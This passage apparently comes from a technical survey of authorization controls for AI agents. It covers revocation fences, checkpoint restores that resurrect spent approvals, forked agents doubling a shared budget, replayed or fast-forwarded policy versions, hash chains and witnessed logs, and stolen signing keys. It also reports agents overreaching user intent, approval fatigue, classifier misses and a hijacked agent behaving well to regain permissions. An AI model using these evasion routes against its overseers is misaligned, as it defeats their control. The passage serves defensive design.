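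The protocol has six steps:

1. The company's ledger retires the root, blocks new grants under it, and fixes the list of services and of messages still in transit.
2. The system finds all work that currently relies on the root.
3. Each service installs its fence.
4. The services account for every message between them. Each message has a unique identifier and must end in exactly one recorded outcome, such as acceptance or rejection.
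5. Each service signs a report on its fence, its remaining work and its messages.
6. A verifier combines the reports and reaches a verdict.

Step 4 is necessary because two services can each truthfully report that they have no outstanding work while a message is traveling between them.

The verifier returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". "Not quiescent" means that it found something specific still open, while "indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting alone never changes either of these verdicts to "quiescent". If a service can neither list its pending work nor install a fence, the verdict should be "indeterminate", because a service with a late payment pending could look exactly like one without.

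Zhu and Wang prove that, under nine assumptions, the verifier never issues a false certificate. The hardest assumptions to meet are probably that the list covers every service the root's work can reach, that each item of work records which roots it relies on, and that each enforcement point applies its fence correctly. The guarantee does not cover effects that bypass the listed enforcement points.

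They also ran 17 scripted cases. In the most informative ones, a worker process had already scheduled an action before anybody tried to stop it:

| Attempt to stop the action | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | 2 | The enforcement point accepted the action both times |
| Cancellation and retirement of the root, but no fence | 1 | The enforcement point accepted the action |
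| Cancellation, retirement of the root and a fence | 2 | The enforcement point rejected the action both times |
| The same, with a restart or a process using outdated records | 2 | The enforcement point rejected the action both times |

All 17 cases had the expected outcome. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 deliberately falsified records. The comparison is good evidence that the fence stops late work and that revoking the grant at its source is not enough. However, the tests ran on one local system with simulated actions and no outside services. A company whose suppliers and banks do not offer fences would often get the verdict "indeterminate".

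### Restoring a saved agent

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an operator can return an agent to an earlier state after an error. A restore resets the agent's memory but not the outside world. If the agent used a single-use approval after the checkpoint, the restored agent may have that approval again and not remember using it.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, call this problem authority resurrection. They also describe action replay, in which a restored agent repeats something it has already done, such as a payment. Services often recognize a repeated request by its reference number, but a language model may write the request slightly differently the second time, and if the reference number changes, the repeat looks like a separate payment. Either problem can be accidental or deliberate.

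ACRFence has two invariants, which are conditions that must hold after every restore:

1. The agent does not repeat an irreversible action.
2. A credential that the agent has used up stays used up.

Zheng and colleagues tested the problem with simulated services. The agent duplicated an action in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. The researchers placed each checkpoint just before the irreversible action, so the results don't measure how often restoring causes duplicates in normal use. Both attempts to reuse a credential succeeded when an approval service checked only the credential's signature, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept a record of used credentials. The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of related faults in all of them.

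Their proposed remedy places software between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log:

- If the call means the same as an earlier one, the software returns the earlier result without repeating the action.
- If the call differs in substance, for example because it has another recipient, the software blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
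- If the call would reuse a spent credential, the software warns the agent before it tries.

Zheng and colleagues had not built this remedy when they published it, and they acknowledge that the model making the comparison could make mistakes or be deceived. For used credentials, a simpler defense already worked in their tests. The service can keep its own set of used identifiers, which only grows and does not change when the agent is restored.

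Even this defense fails if somebody restores the service's records too. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after Vault was restored from a snapshot. A set of revoked or used identifiers therefore needs protection from rollback as well as deletion.

A more ambitious approach checks the whole task before allowing a restore. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains approval for one purchase and authorizes payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L and tries to merge the result into the current task. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or payment, so the agent might request a second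 approval or pay both suppliers.

The proposed system keeps a record that the agent cannot change, and restoring a checkpoint does not erase it. When the restored agent reaches the approval step again, the system reuses the original approval instead of issuing another. Before any fork, restore or merge, a checker lists all the ways to finish the task within the policy and removes those that could leave a required result impossible to reach. If no safe way remains, it refuses the operation and produces a proof. Otherwise, it permits exactly the safe ways to continue.

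A simple log of approvals would not be enough for this. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with the same calls and authorizations can require opposite verdicts if they differ in which calls refer to the same action. The system has to know, for example, whether a restored call to approve a purchase concerns the laptop the school has already approved or a different one.

The researchers verified the core of the checker in the proof language Lean and ran 19 tests of the program. The main obstacle to using the system is that it needs a finite list of the relevant calls, their possible orders and the required results before it allows a change. A fixed purchasing process can supply such a list, but it would be much harder to write one for an agent that works out its task as it goes.

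Rollback is also neglected in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It found much more work on storing and retrieving this information than on controlling or recovering it, and describes rollback as "the rarest capability". The survey is selective and does not measure how many commercial products support safe rollback, but it suggests that operators should not assume a framework handles rollback correctly. It covers stored permissions and credentials as well as memories, and an instruction left in memory can continue to influence an agent after its user has withdrawn it.

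### Copies that share one budget

An operator can also use a saved agent to start a second one while the first is still running. Zhu and Wang (2026) study this problem in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, which covers agents that change their own code and create successors. Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 forks into two, each with a limit of 100. A check that compares each successor with the parent approves both, because neither limit exceeds the parent's, but together they can spend 200. Attenuation has the same weakness when it limits each delegate separately.

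Their protocol keeps the accounts in a ledger that the agents cannot change. The ledger treats each authorized version of an agent as a generation, with its own identifier, one parent and a new sequence number. Two generations are different even if their code is identical. When a parent forks, its children's budgets must satisfy

sum of the children's budgets ≤ parent's original budget − amount the parent has spent

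If the parent has spent 25 of its 100, its children could receive 45 and 30. The parent loses its authority in the same transaction that gives the children theirs, so the parent and its children never have spending authority at the same time. The ledger also checks the total over the lifetime of the root grant, which here is 25 + 45 + 30 = 100. Further forks divide what is left in the same way, so creating more copies never increases the total budget.

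Copies with different permissions could also combine them to leak data, as the file reader and web client do in Schneider and colleagues' example. The protocol therefore requires a single generation to have authority for the whole action, and it can prohibit certain combinations of permissions across the population. The version that Zhu and Wang tested does not let two active generations hold the same permission. One copy of the invoice agent could pay Alder and the other could pay Birch, but they could not both pay Alder.

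The ledger checks each generation's lineage against a revoked set that only grows, just as an enforcement point can do for grants. A descendant that was offline during the revocation needs no notice, because the ledger will reject its next protected action. Normal replacement, by contrast, ends the parent's authority without adding the parent to the revoked set, so its successors can continue.

Authority can return only through a new root grant from an issuer the agent does not control. The ledger accepts such a grant only when no generation in the population is active. The old revocations and the limit on what the whole population may hold at once remain in force.

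The protocol treats a rollback as a new generation that uses old code. The rollback needs a new sequence number, new evidence from an independent certifier and a new authorization, and it cannot recover anything its predecessors spent. If the invoice agent has spent 90 of its budget of 100 and the company returns it to last week's code, the restored agent has at most 10 left to spend.

Zhu and Wang prove these guarantees under ten assumptions, which amount to the following:

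- Every protected action passes through an enforcement point that checks the generation, its ancestors, its permissions and its remaining budget.
- Identities, grants and certifications are authentic, and whoever certifies a new generation is independent of the agent that proposed it.
- The ledger knows every generation's parent, and no generation has more than one.
- Nobody can rewrite the ledger, its records survive crashes, and each transfer of authority happens completely or not at all.
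- Each authorization specifies exactly which generations give up and receive authority, and the ledger confirms that the transfer stays within every limit.
- The system's description of each action leaves out nothing that matters to the policy, and its rules for adding up authority never understate the total.
- Every later transfer or new action has to pass a check against the revoked set, and repeating an identical request does not carry out the action or charge the budget twice.

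The researchers tested the protocol on 32 scripted cases, of which the system should have permitted 14 and refused 18. They compared it with simplified versions of four other rules:

| Rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Permit actions while the agent's session and grant last | 14 of 32 |
| Refuse any agent whose code or settings have changed | 18 of 32 |
| Revoke credentials along the chain of delegation | 23 of 32 |
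| Check each successor separately against its parent's limits | 29 of 32 |
| Zhu and Wang's full protocol | 32 of 32 |

The researchers chose the cases and defined the correct answers, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program follows its own rules. The score of 29 out of 32 overstates how well separate checks work, because most of the cases concern changes to a single agent, which separate checks handle well. One of the three errors was the copied budget, which the protocol is designed to prevent.

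In other tests, the researchers stopped the program at 16 points during a transfer of authority. Each time, it recovered to a state in which exactly one of the old and new generations was active. The protocol also made the same 32 decisions when the researchers connected it to two public systems for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each of these tests involved only one real descendant or code change, so they are weak evidence about large populations that change quickly.

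The prototype does not verify signatures or confirm who is sending a command, which a real deployment would have to do. It also has no way to merge two generations or move unspent money between them. If the copy that pays Alder runs out of money while the copy that pays Birch still has 30, the company has to stop both and issue a new root grant before it can use the 30 for Alder.

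## Version numbers and hash chains

A narrower policy has no effect at an enforcement point that still uses an older one. Suppose the company's finance office has signed three versions of the invoice agent's policy:

| Version | Payments to registered suppliers | Mail |
|---|---|---|
| P(1) | Up to 500 | To suppliers and accounts staff |
| P(2) | Up to 50 | To suppliers and accounts staff |
| P(3) | Up to 50 | To accounts staff only |

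Somebody then sends P(1) to the payment service again, either in an attack or while restoring a backup. The signature on P(1) is still valid, because a signature proves who issued a policy but not that it is the latest one. The payment service also needs freshness, the assurance that no newer policy has replaced this one.

### A version number that never falls

The simplest defense is to put a version number inside the signed policy and have each enforcement point remember the highest number it has accepted. If that number is m and a policy with version v arrives, the enforcement point does the following:

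1. It checks the signature and rejects the policy if the signature is invalid.
2. If v is less than m, it rejects the policy and raises an alarm.
3. If v equals m, it keeps the policy it already has.
4. If v is greater than m, it saves v as the new m and switches to the new policy.

The payment service has m = 3, so it rejects P(1). The finance office's signature has to cover the version number as well as the policy, or an attacker could relabel P(1) as version 4.

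Software updates need the same protection, because an old program with a known flaw is as useful to an attacker as an old policy. The Update Framework is a specification for distributing updates safely. Work on it began in 2009, building on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. The framework compares version numbers to prevent the reuse of an old version, known in the specification as a rollback attack.

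The comparison works only if the software retains m. AVID (2026), a database of vulnerabilities relevant to AI, describes a flaw in go-tuf, which implements The Update Framework. For most of its files, go-tuf compared each new version with zero instead of the stored version, so the check always passed. Restoring an enforcement point from a backup can also reset m. The company should therefore keep m, like its set of revoked identifiers, somewhere that a restore does not affect, such as a hardware counter or a separate service.

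An attacker who briefly gains the ability to sign policies could also exploit the rule by issuing version 1,000,000. Every enforcement point that accepted it would then reject the company's real policies as old. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the operator replaces the affected keys, and clients then delete the version records that those keys had signed. Clients still reject the old files because they no longer trust the keys that signed them.

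### A minimum accepted version

Tokens, approvals and queued calls can also carry a version number. An enforcement point can cancel all the old ones at once by storing a minimum version, often called an epoch, and rejecting anything below it.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes this for signed policies, tokens and logs. The epoch rises whenever the company replaces a signing key. If somebody steals a key, the company responds in this order:

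1. It revokes the compromised epoch and raises the minimum at every enforcement point.
2. It reissues legitimate policies and tokens under a new epoch.
3. It invalidates all tokens attached to the old epoch.
4. It uses the logs to recheck actions that went through while the thief may have had the key.

The stolen key keeps working wherever the new minimum has not yet arrived, so Goujon treats this delay as the critical quantity to measure. The design is conceptual, and Goujon reports no measurements.

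The minimum doesn't have to rise with every version. Trusted Firmware-M, a project that produces secure start-up software for small processors, keeps a security counter separate from the version number. The project's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* explains that developers raise the counter only when a release fixes a security flaw. A device can then return to an earlier release unless that would bring back a flaw that developers have fixed. According to MITRE's *MID 030*, if the minimum rises automatically and a new release turns out to be faulty, the user cannot return to the last one that worked.

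Under a monotonic permission policy, the minimum version has to rise with every narrowing, as it would for a security fix. If the company cuts the payment limit to 50 but leaves the minimum at version 1, the agent can regain the old limit through P(1). The minimum can stay the same when the company only renames a rule.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* similarly does not require the epoch to advance when a change leaves the agent's effective authority the same. However, its enforcement point is stricter about requests and rejects any whose epoch differs from the current one. The agent can still ask for a new decision under the current policy, so a rejection does not permanently ban the action.

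### Undoing a change

Suppose the company discovers that P(3) mistakenly stops the agent from sending payment notices to suppliers. The company wants to return to the rules in P(2), but its enforcement points reject any version below 3.

Lowering the minimum to 2 would solve the immediate problem, but it would also readmit everything else from version 2, including any tokens the company had canceled by raising the minimum. Goujon therefore recommends republishing the old content under a new number and then revoking the tokens issued under the faulty version. The company would publish the rules of P(2) as version 4 and never lower the minimum.

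Version 4 lets the agent write to suppliers again, so it expands P(3) even though the version number has gone up. A rising version number prevents an old policy from returning unnoticed, but it doesn't determine whether the company may restore the old permissions. Under a strictly monotonic policy, the company may not restore them. If P(3) had instead widened the policy by mistake, republishing P(2) would narrow it and need no approval.

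### A hash chain for three policies

A version number gives a policy's place in the sequence but does not show what came before it. A hash chain lets an auditor use one short digest to confirm, for example, that the payment limit was 50 in version 2 and that nobody has since removed a version from the archive.

The chain uses a hash function H, which turns any input into a digest of fixed length. In practice, nobody can find two inputs with the same digest. Unlike the HMAC in a macaroon, H needs no secret key, so anyone can compute it. If h(0) is a fixed starting value, each later digest covers the previous digest and the next policy:

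h(n) = H(h(n−1), P(n))

For the company's three policies, this gives:

h(1) = H(h(0), P(1))

h(2) = H(h(1), P(2))

h(3) = H(h(2), P(3))

The finance office signs h(3) together with the number 3. An auditor who has the signed digest and the three policies can then recompute the chain. If somebody has tampered with the archive, the result will differ from h(3):

| Tampering | What the auditor computes instead of h(3) |
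|---|---|
| Raising the limit in P(2) to 500, which produces P*(2) | H(H(h(1), P*(2)), P(3)) |
| Swapping P(2) and P(3) | H(H(h(1), P(3)), P(2)) |
| Removing P(2) | H(h(1), P(3)) |

The program must combine the inputs to H unambiguously. If it just joined the strings, "12" followed by "3" would produce the same input as "1" followed by "23". *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), which protects an agent's log with a chain, avoids this by encoding each entry in a standard form and including its position. It also uses a keyed digest, so an attacker without the key cannot build a replacement chain.

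With an ordinary hash, anyone who can rewrite the whole archive can also compute a new chain for it. The auditor can detect this only by comparing the new chain with a trustworthy copy of h(3) from elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, therefore lets operators copy the latest digest of its log to external append-only storage. Its chain covers digests of sensitive content rather than the content itself, so the operator can delete personal data and still verify every decision.

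*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested these limits by tampering with a log of 10,000 agent events at ten positions, including the last two. The chain alone was enough to detect a change to the second-to-last event, because the last event contained its digest. It was not enough to detect a change to the last event, because no later event contained that event's digest. A separate commitment to each batch of events made this change detectable too. The signature on h(3) serves the same purpose for the company's policies.

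### What a valid chain can hide

Four problems can remain even when every digest and signature is correct:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A new version expands the agent's permissions | Test containment at every link |
| An enforcement point has forgotten the latest digest and accepts a shorter chain | Protect a counter from rollback, and give policies an expiry date |
| Two enforcement points receive different branches of the chain | Use a public log with witnesses |
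| Someone steals the signing key and extends the chain | Require several signers |

### Expansions at a valid link

Suppose the company republishes the rules of P(1) as version 4, which raises the payment limit from 50 back to 500. The new digest, h(4) = H(h(3), P(4)), is still valid because the hash function treats a policy as a string of characters and cannot determine which calls the policy permits.

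The enforcement point therefore has to run a containment test like Progent's at every link and require separate approval for any expansion.

An enforcement point that has been offline must check every link in the chain that it missed. Suppose the payment service still has P(1) when it reconnects and receives P(4). Comparing P(1) directly with P(4) shows no expansion, because they have the same rules. But P(4) restores permissions that P(2) and P(3) removed, and the service can detect this only by comparing each version with the one before it.

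The Update Framework has a similar rule for its root file, which lists the keys clients should trust. A client that is several versions behind must fetch and verify every version in between, each numbered exactly one higher than the last, so the operator has to keep all old versions available. The framework does not check whether a new file grants more permissions than the old one, so a company using it to distribute policies would have to add the containment test itself.

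### Shortened chains and stale policies

If somebody removes P(3) from the end of the chain, P(1), P(2) and a genuine signature on h(2) remain. These form a valid chain, which was current until the company published P(3). A payment service that has recorded version 3 will reject the shortened chain, but a newly installed one has no record to compare it with.

*Safety Does Not Compose* detects shortened logs with a protected checkpoint that records the latest digest and the length of the log. Restoring an earlier log does not reset the protected counters, so the mismatch is visible. A checkpoint can't protect entries added after it, but the system makes a new one on each pass through the agent's loop, which keeps the gap short. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, lets the operator choose how often to sign the latest digest or store it with a separate trusted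 service. A high-risk robot might do this after every privileged action, and a simulator only at the end of each mission.

A counter does not help against an attacker who blocks new policies. If the payment service has P(2) and never receives P(3), the version number never falls, so the counter reveals no attack. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this an indefinite freeze attack and concludes that, in general, trust should expire if nobody renews it.

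The Update Framework combines version numbers with expiry dates in four kinds of signed file. A company could use them for its agents' policies as follows:

| File | What it would contain | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that may sign the other files | The version is exactly one higher, and enough holders of both the old and new keys have signed |
| Timestamp | The digest of the latest snapshot file | The version has risen, and the file has not expired |
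| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | The digest matches the timestamp file, no listed version has fallen, and no targets file has disappeared from the list |
| Targets | The digests of the policies themselves | The version matches the snapshot file |

When different departments sign different policies, the snapshot file prevents an attacker from combining the latest payment policy with an old mail policy that was never in force alongside it.

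An automated process renews the timestamp file frequently. If each file is valid for two hours, an attacker who blocks all new files can hide P(3) for at most two hours after the company publishes it. The payment service then detects that its timestamp has expired. The framework leaves the next step to the application, but for permissions the safe choice is to block the agent's calls until a current policy arrives. The expiry check requires the payment service to have a reliable clock, and blocking calls means that a long failure at the company's policy server can stop the agent altogether.

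Stale policies also arise without an attacker. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that handled identity checks at a regulated financial institution. The compliance team dropped an extra check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agent kept applying the old rule while the new document waited for a person to approve it for the agent's use. The institution's internal auditors found the problem, which the system's monitoring had missed. The institution kept the approval step but now sends affected cases to human reviewers. Because the old rule was stricter than the new one, the failure delayed customers but did not give the agent extra authority. The same lag could be dangerous if the new policy were stricter.

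### Different branches for different readers

A dishonest or compromised policy server could send P(3) to the payment service and a different third version, P′(3), to the mail service. Both versions extend h(2), so each service receives a valid chain with a rising version number. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, the system could not detect such forks until it stored its digests with an outside party. It then detected all ten forks.

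Website certificates have the same weakness, because a site owner may never see a certificate that someone else obtained in the site's name. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe certificate logs that anyone can inspect. Each log is append-only, meaning its operator may add entries but never change or remove them.

The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single digest, the root, covers the whole log. When the log grows, its operator can produce a consistency proof, which shows that the old log is the beginning of the new one. For a log with n entries, the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 digests, or 21 for a million entries. With a simple hash chain, a reader would have to process every entry added since the last check.

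Monitors are programs that fetch every new entry and look for suspicious ones. The company could run a monitor that applies the containment test to each new policy and warns the finance office of any expansion. The warning may come too late to stop the first misuse. Even when a certificate log works correctly, someone can use a wrongly issued certificate for up to twice the log's maximum publishing delay before anyone can inspect it.

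The logs also don't fully solve the problem of different branches. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can show different versions of itself to different clients. Clients could catch this by comparing what they have received, but the standard does not specify how.

Newer transparency logs add witnesses, which are independent servers that check each new state of a log. *tlog cosignature* specifies that a witness signs a log's state to confirm that it has verified the log's consistency. Clients then require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses. Valsorda notes that clients also check proof that an entry is in the log, which is an improvement on Certificate Transparency, where they usually rely on a signed promise to include it.

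The required number of signatures determines how many witnesses would have to cheat for clients to accept two conflicting branches. Suppose there are M witnesses, clients require signatures from N of them, and honest witnesses never sign conflicting branches. If both branches have enough signatures, at least 2N − M witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and a requirement of three, one dishonest witness could be enough. If clients required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest, but the company could then tolerate only one witness being offline.

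*AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems, warns that even an independent witness may be dishonest or compromised, so a single witness's signature can't rule out a second branch. Witnesses also don't evaluate a log's contents, as Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains. They could confirm that the payment and mail services receive the same policy, but not that the policy is safe. A company that wants to keep its policies private can therefore log only their digests and run the containment test itself.

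### A stolen signing key

If the finance office signs with a single key, anyone who steals it can publish version 4 with a limit of 5,000. The version number is higher, the digest is correct, and the witnesses can correctly confirm that everyone sees the same chain. The containment test would flag the expansion, but if the same key also signs approvals, the thief can approve it.

Requiring several signatures makes this harder. In The Update Framework, each role can have several keys and a threshold, which is the number of signatures it needs. Each key counts only once, even if it appears several times. To replace the root keys, the operator needs enough signatures from both the old and new sets. If the old threshold is two and the new one is three, the new root file needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new ones.

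The framework also limits what each key can do. The timestamp key has to be online because a program uses it automatically, but someone who steals only that key cannot write a new policy. The thief could keep signing the old snapshot as current, which would hide later restrictions but not add permissions beyond those in the old policy. The root keys should stay offline. If attackers obtain enough of them to meet the threshold, the operator has to distribute new root keys by some other route, and according to the specification, safe recovery is nearly impossible.

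Goujon applies the same principle to five separate keys, including one for policies, one for tokens and one for sealing the logs. No person or program may hold more than one, so someone who authorizes an action cannot also erase the record of it. Goujon acknowledges that an insider who legitimately holds a key and signs a malicious policy is still hard to stop. Separate key holders and a second approver help, but an enforcement point cannot tell such a policy from a legitimate one.

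### Mandato's signed log

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, combines several of these methods in a proxy between an agent and its tools. A signed document, called a mandate, names the agent, the tools it may use, the limits on their arguments and the period of validity. The proxy checks every call against the mandate and adds its decision to a log, whether it permits the call or refuses it. The digest of each entry is

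h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ record_i)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Each record refers to the exact mandates and versions that the proxy applied. An auditor can therefore establish which policy was in force for a particular payment.

The chain records past decisions but does not ensure that the mandate was current. For that, the enforcement point relies on recent revocation data and refuses calls when its latest revocation list is older than a set limit. If the limit is ten minutes, an enforcement point that has lost contact with the source of revocations can keep accepting a revoked mandate for at most about ten minutes. A shorter limit reduces this period but makes harmless network failures more likely to interrupt the agent.

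Mandato also sends a digest of its log to an outside timestamping service at regular intervals. Racioppi acknowledges that the operator could suppress entries before the next timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or additional signers. The system is still under construction. Racioppi has published a plan for measuring its speed and the completeness of its log, but no results yet.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log outside the software detected all 28. Mandato's log should be more complete than one kept by the agent's software, because the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy. But if an administrator could change the payment service's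 settings directly, the agent might gain permissions that never appeared in the policy chain.

### Rejecting actions based on an old version

An agent may also prepare an action under one version of a policy and submit it after the next version takes effect. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated teams of two, four or eight agents. In half of the cases, the policy changed from allowing an action to forbidding it, and in the other half, from forbidding it to allowing it. A "wrong commit" was an action that went through even though the current policy forbade it.

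| Method | Wrong commits | Required authorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Use a saved copy of the old policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Read the current policy again before proposing an action | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Read it again, then check the proposal with a version gate | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

With the old policy, the agents carried out every action that had become forbidden and none that had become permitted. Almost all of the improvement came from rereading the current policy. The version gate, which checked that each proposal matched the current version and had a correct record of its origins, prevented one more wrong commit but also blocked 37 legitimate actions.

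Many of those refusals may have been avoidable. Elsewhere in the study, models that kept their own records of where information came from produced a complete record in only 69% of cases, while ordinary software always did. If similar errors caused the refusals, having software attach the version and origins to each proposal would prevent many of them.

A separate test started with proposals that were already out of date. The gate blocked every wrong commit, but the teams completed none of the 120 authorized actions. Telling the agent what was wrong and letting it retry once did not help, since none of the new proposals met all the requirements. When the agents wrote their proposals from the current policy, they completed all 120 actions, again with no wrong commits. An operator should give agents the new policy as soon as it takes effect and keep the version gate as a backstop, since rereading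 alone still let one forbidden action through.

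## Who may lift a restriction, and what it costs never to lift one

Once every enforcement point applies the latest policy, the company still has to decide who may publish a wider one. Under a strictly monotonic policy, nobody may. The argument for making restrictions permanent has three premises:

1. Requests to widen a policy arrive through channels that an attacker can write to.
2. Neither people nor programs can reliably tell good requests from bad ones.
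3. A wrong expansion costs more than a wrong denial.

If all three hold, the company does better to refuse every expansion than to try to pick out the good ones.

### Attackers can write the requests

The supplier with the new billing office and the thief who wants the ledger both reach the invoice agent by email, but the approval can come through a different channel. A manager could confirm the new address on a phone that the agent cannot reach. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that such an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it is tied to exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already apply the second condition to human payers. The code a payer enters is tied to the amount and the payee on the screen, and changing either invalidates it.

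A separate channel confirms who approved the request but not whether the reason given for it is true. If the manager's only evidence is the supplier's email, the attacker still controls that evidence. The objection succeeds only if the manager also checks with an independent source, for example by phoning the supplier at a number the company already had.

In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) answer another objection, that an agent could earn wider permissions through good work. They reply that test results, error rates and task histories often come from the same session that would gain the authority. In their model, such evidence can restore permissions beneath a fixed ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. A hijacked agent could behave well until it qualified for restored permissions, so the ceiling is the only firm limit on what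 it could do.

### Approvers miss bad requests

People who face many permission prompts tend to stop reading them (approval fatigue). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its prompts. Most of those are probably harmless. But in an experiment that included one prompt with a clearly dangerous command in each session, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual.

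Writing rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its instructions. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than a group that reviewed every action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. A monotonic policy avoids this failure because it commits the operator to "never".

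The best objection is that software now reviews requests much better than people do. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In a separate test by an outside firm, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. Anthropic was promoting its own product, but these are large differences.

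They weaken the premise without refuting it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite its history. Deciding whether a supplier's email justifies a new address requires the same kind of judgment. Wrongly approving a new rule also does more damage than wrongly approving one call, because the rule lets through every later call that fits it.

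### Wrong expansions usually cost more

Suppose a request to widen the policy is genuine with probability q. A wrong expansion would cost the company L, and a wrong denial would cost it C. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − q)L and refusing has an expected cost of qC, so the company should approve only if

q > L / (L + C)

If a fraudulent payee could collect ten payments of 500 before anyone noticed, L is 5,000. If a wrong denial means a late fee of 50, the company should approve only when it is more than 99% sure the payee is legitimate. But if a wrong denial would stop a delivery and also cost 5,000, the threshold falls to 50%.

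Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the job. Denials can also cause mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report on a year of agent deployments in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information. The same report found that broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences, which supports the premise in general. The argument is strong against automatic expansions that rely on untrusted text, but weaker against expansions that someone has independently checked, especially when refusing would have serious consequences.

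### What a runtime can safely accept

Many coding agents let a party other than the operator, such as a security plugin or a phone app, answer permission prompts. An answer may include a policy update, such as "always allow this". *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) works out which updates a runtime, the software that runs the agent, can accept without losing the operator's restrictions. It also shows that, in several deployed agents, a party trusted only to answer prompts could weaken those restrictions.

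Let D(P) be the set of calls that policy P denies outright. Every other call either runs automatically or can run once the other party approves it. If both kinds count as permitted, D(P) contains exactly the calls outside the permitted set A(P). A filter decides whether the runtime applies each update. The filter is safe if no call that the operator's starting policy P0 denies ever becomes permitted, whatever updates the other party sends.

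Suppose the filter can read the update and the current policy, but the runtime does not record who wrote each rule. Fei and colleagues prove that the filter is safe exactly when every change it accepts, from P to P′, satisfies

D(P′) ⊇ D(P)

In other words, the filter may accept only narrowings and changes that leave the allowed set as it was. The proof has two directions:

- **The condition is sufficient.** If every accepted change meets it, then D(P0) ⊆ D(P1) ⊆ D(P2) and so on. Every call that P0 denies therefore stays denied.
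- **The condition is necessary.** Suppose the filter accepts a change from P to P′ that permits some call x, which P denied. Now consider another run in which the operator wrote P as the starting policy. The filter has the same information in both runs, so it accepts the same change. This permits x against the operator's wishes, so the filter is not safe.

The second half assumes that P leaves at least one call open to approval, since otherwise there would be no prompt to answer. A filter that cannot read the current policy must be even stricter, accepting only updates that meet the condition under every possible policy.

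The bound holds for every program that reads the rules. If a network filter permits only listed sites, adding a site loosens the filter, even if doing so doesn't affect the main permission check.

### What a record of authors adds

Suppose the company has denied payments to Birch during a contract dispute. Its fraud-screening service also adds a rule denying payments to Alder after a suspicious email. An hour later, the service finds that the email was harmless and requests permission to delete its rule.

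If the runtime doesn't record who wrote each of the two deny rules, it has to refuse the deletion, because the rule about Alder might be the company's. Recording each rule's author lets the runtime allow the service to delete its own rule while still protecting the company's rule about Birch. If the company had written a separate rule denying payments to Alder, those payments would stay blocked.

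Let D_c(P) be the set of calls denied by the rules that author c wrote. When party e sends an update, the filter can accept it if

D_c(P′) ⊇ D_c(P) for every author c other than e

The filter has to compare each author's rules separately. If it checked only whether each step permitted a call that somebody else had denied, the screening service could remove the company's rule about Birch by copying it, deleting the original and then deleting the copy. The first deletion would pass because the copy would still deny the same calls, and the second would pass because the copy would belong to the service. The condition above rules out the first deletion.

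With this record, the policy as a whole is no longer monotonic, because the service can lift its own restrictions. But no outside party can loosen the company's restrictions. The runtime needs a separate label for each party, since two services that shared one could lift each other's restrictions. It also has to keep the labels where none of these parties can edit them.

### The difficulty of comparing rules

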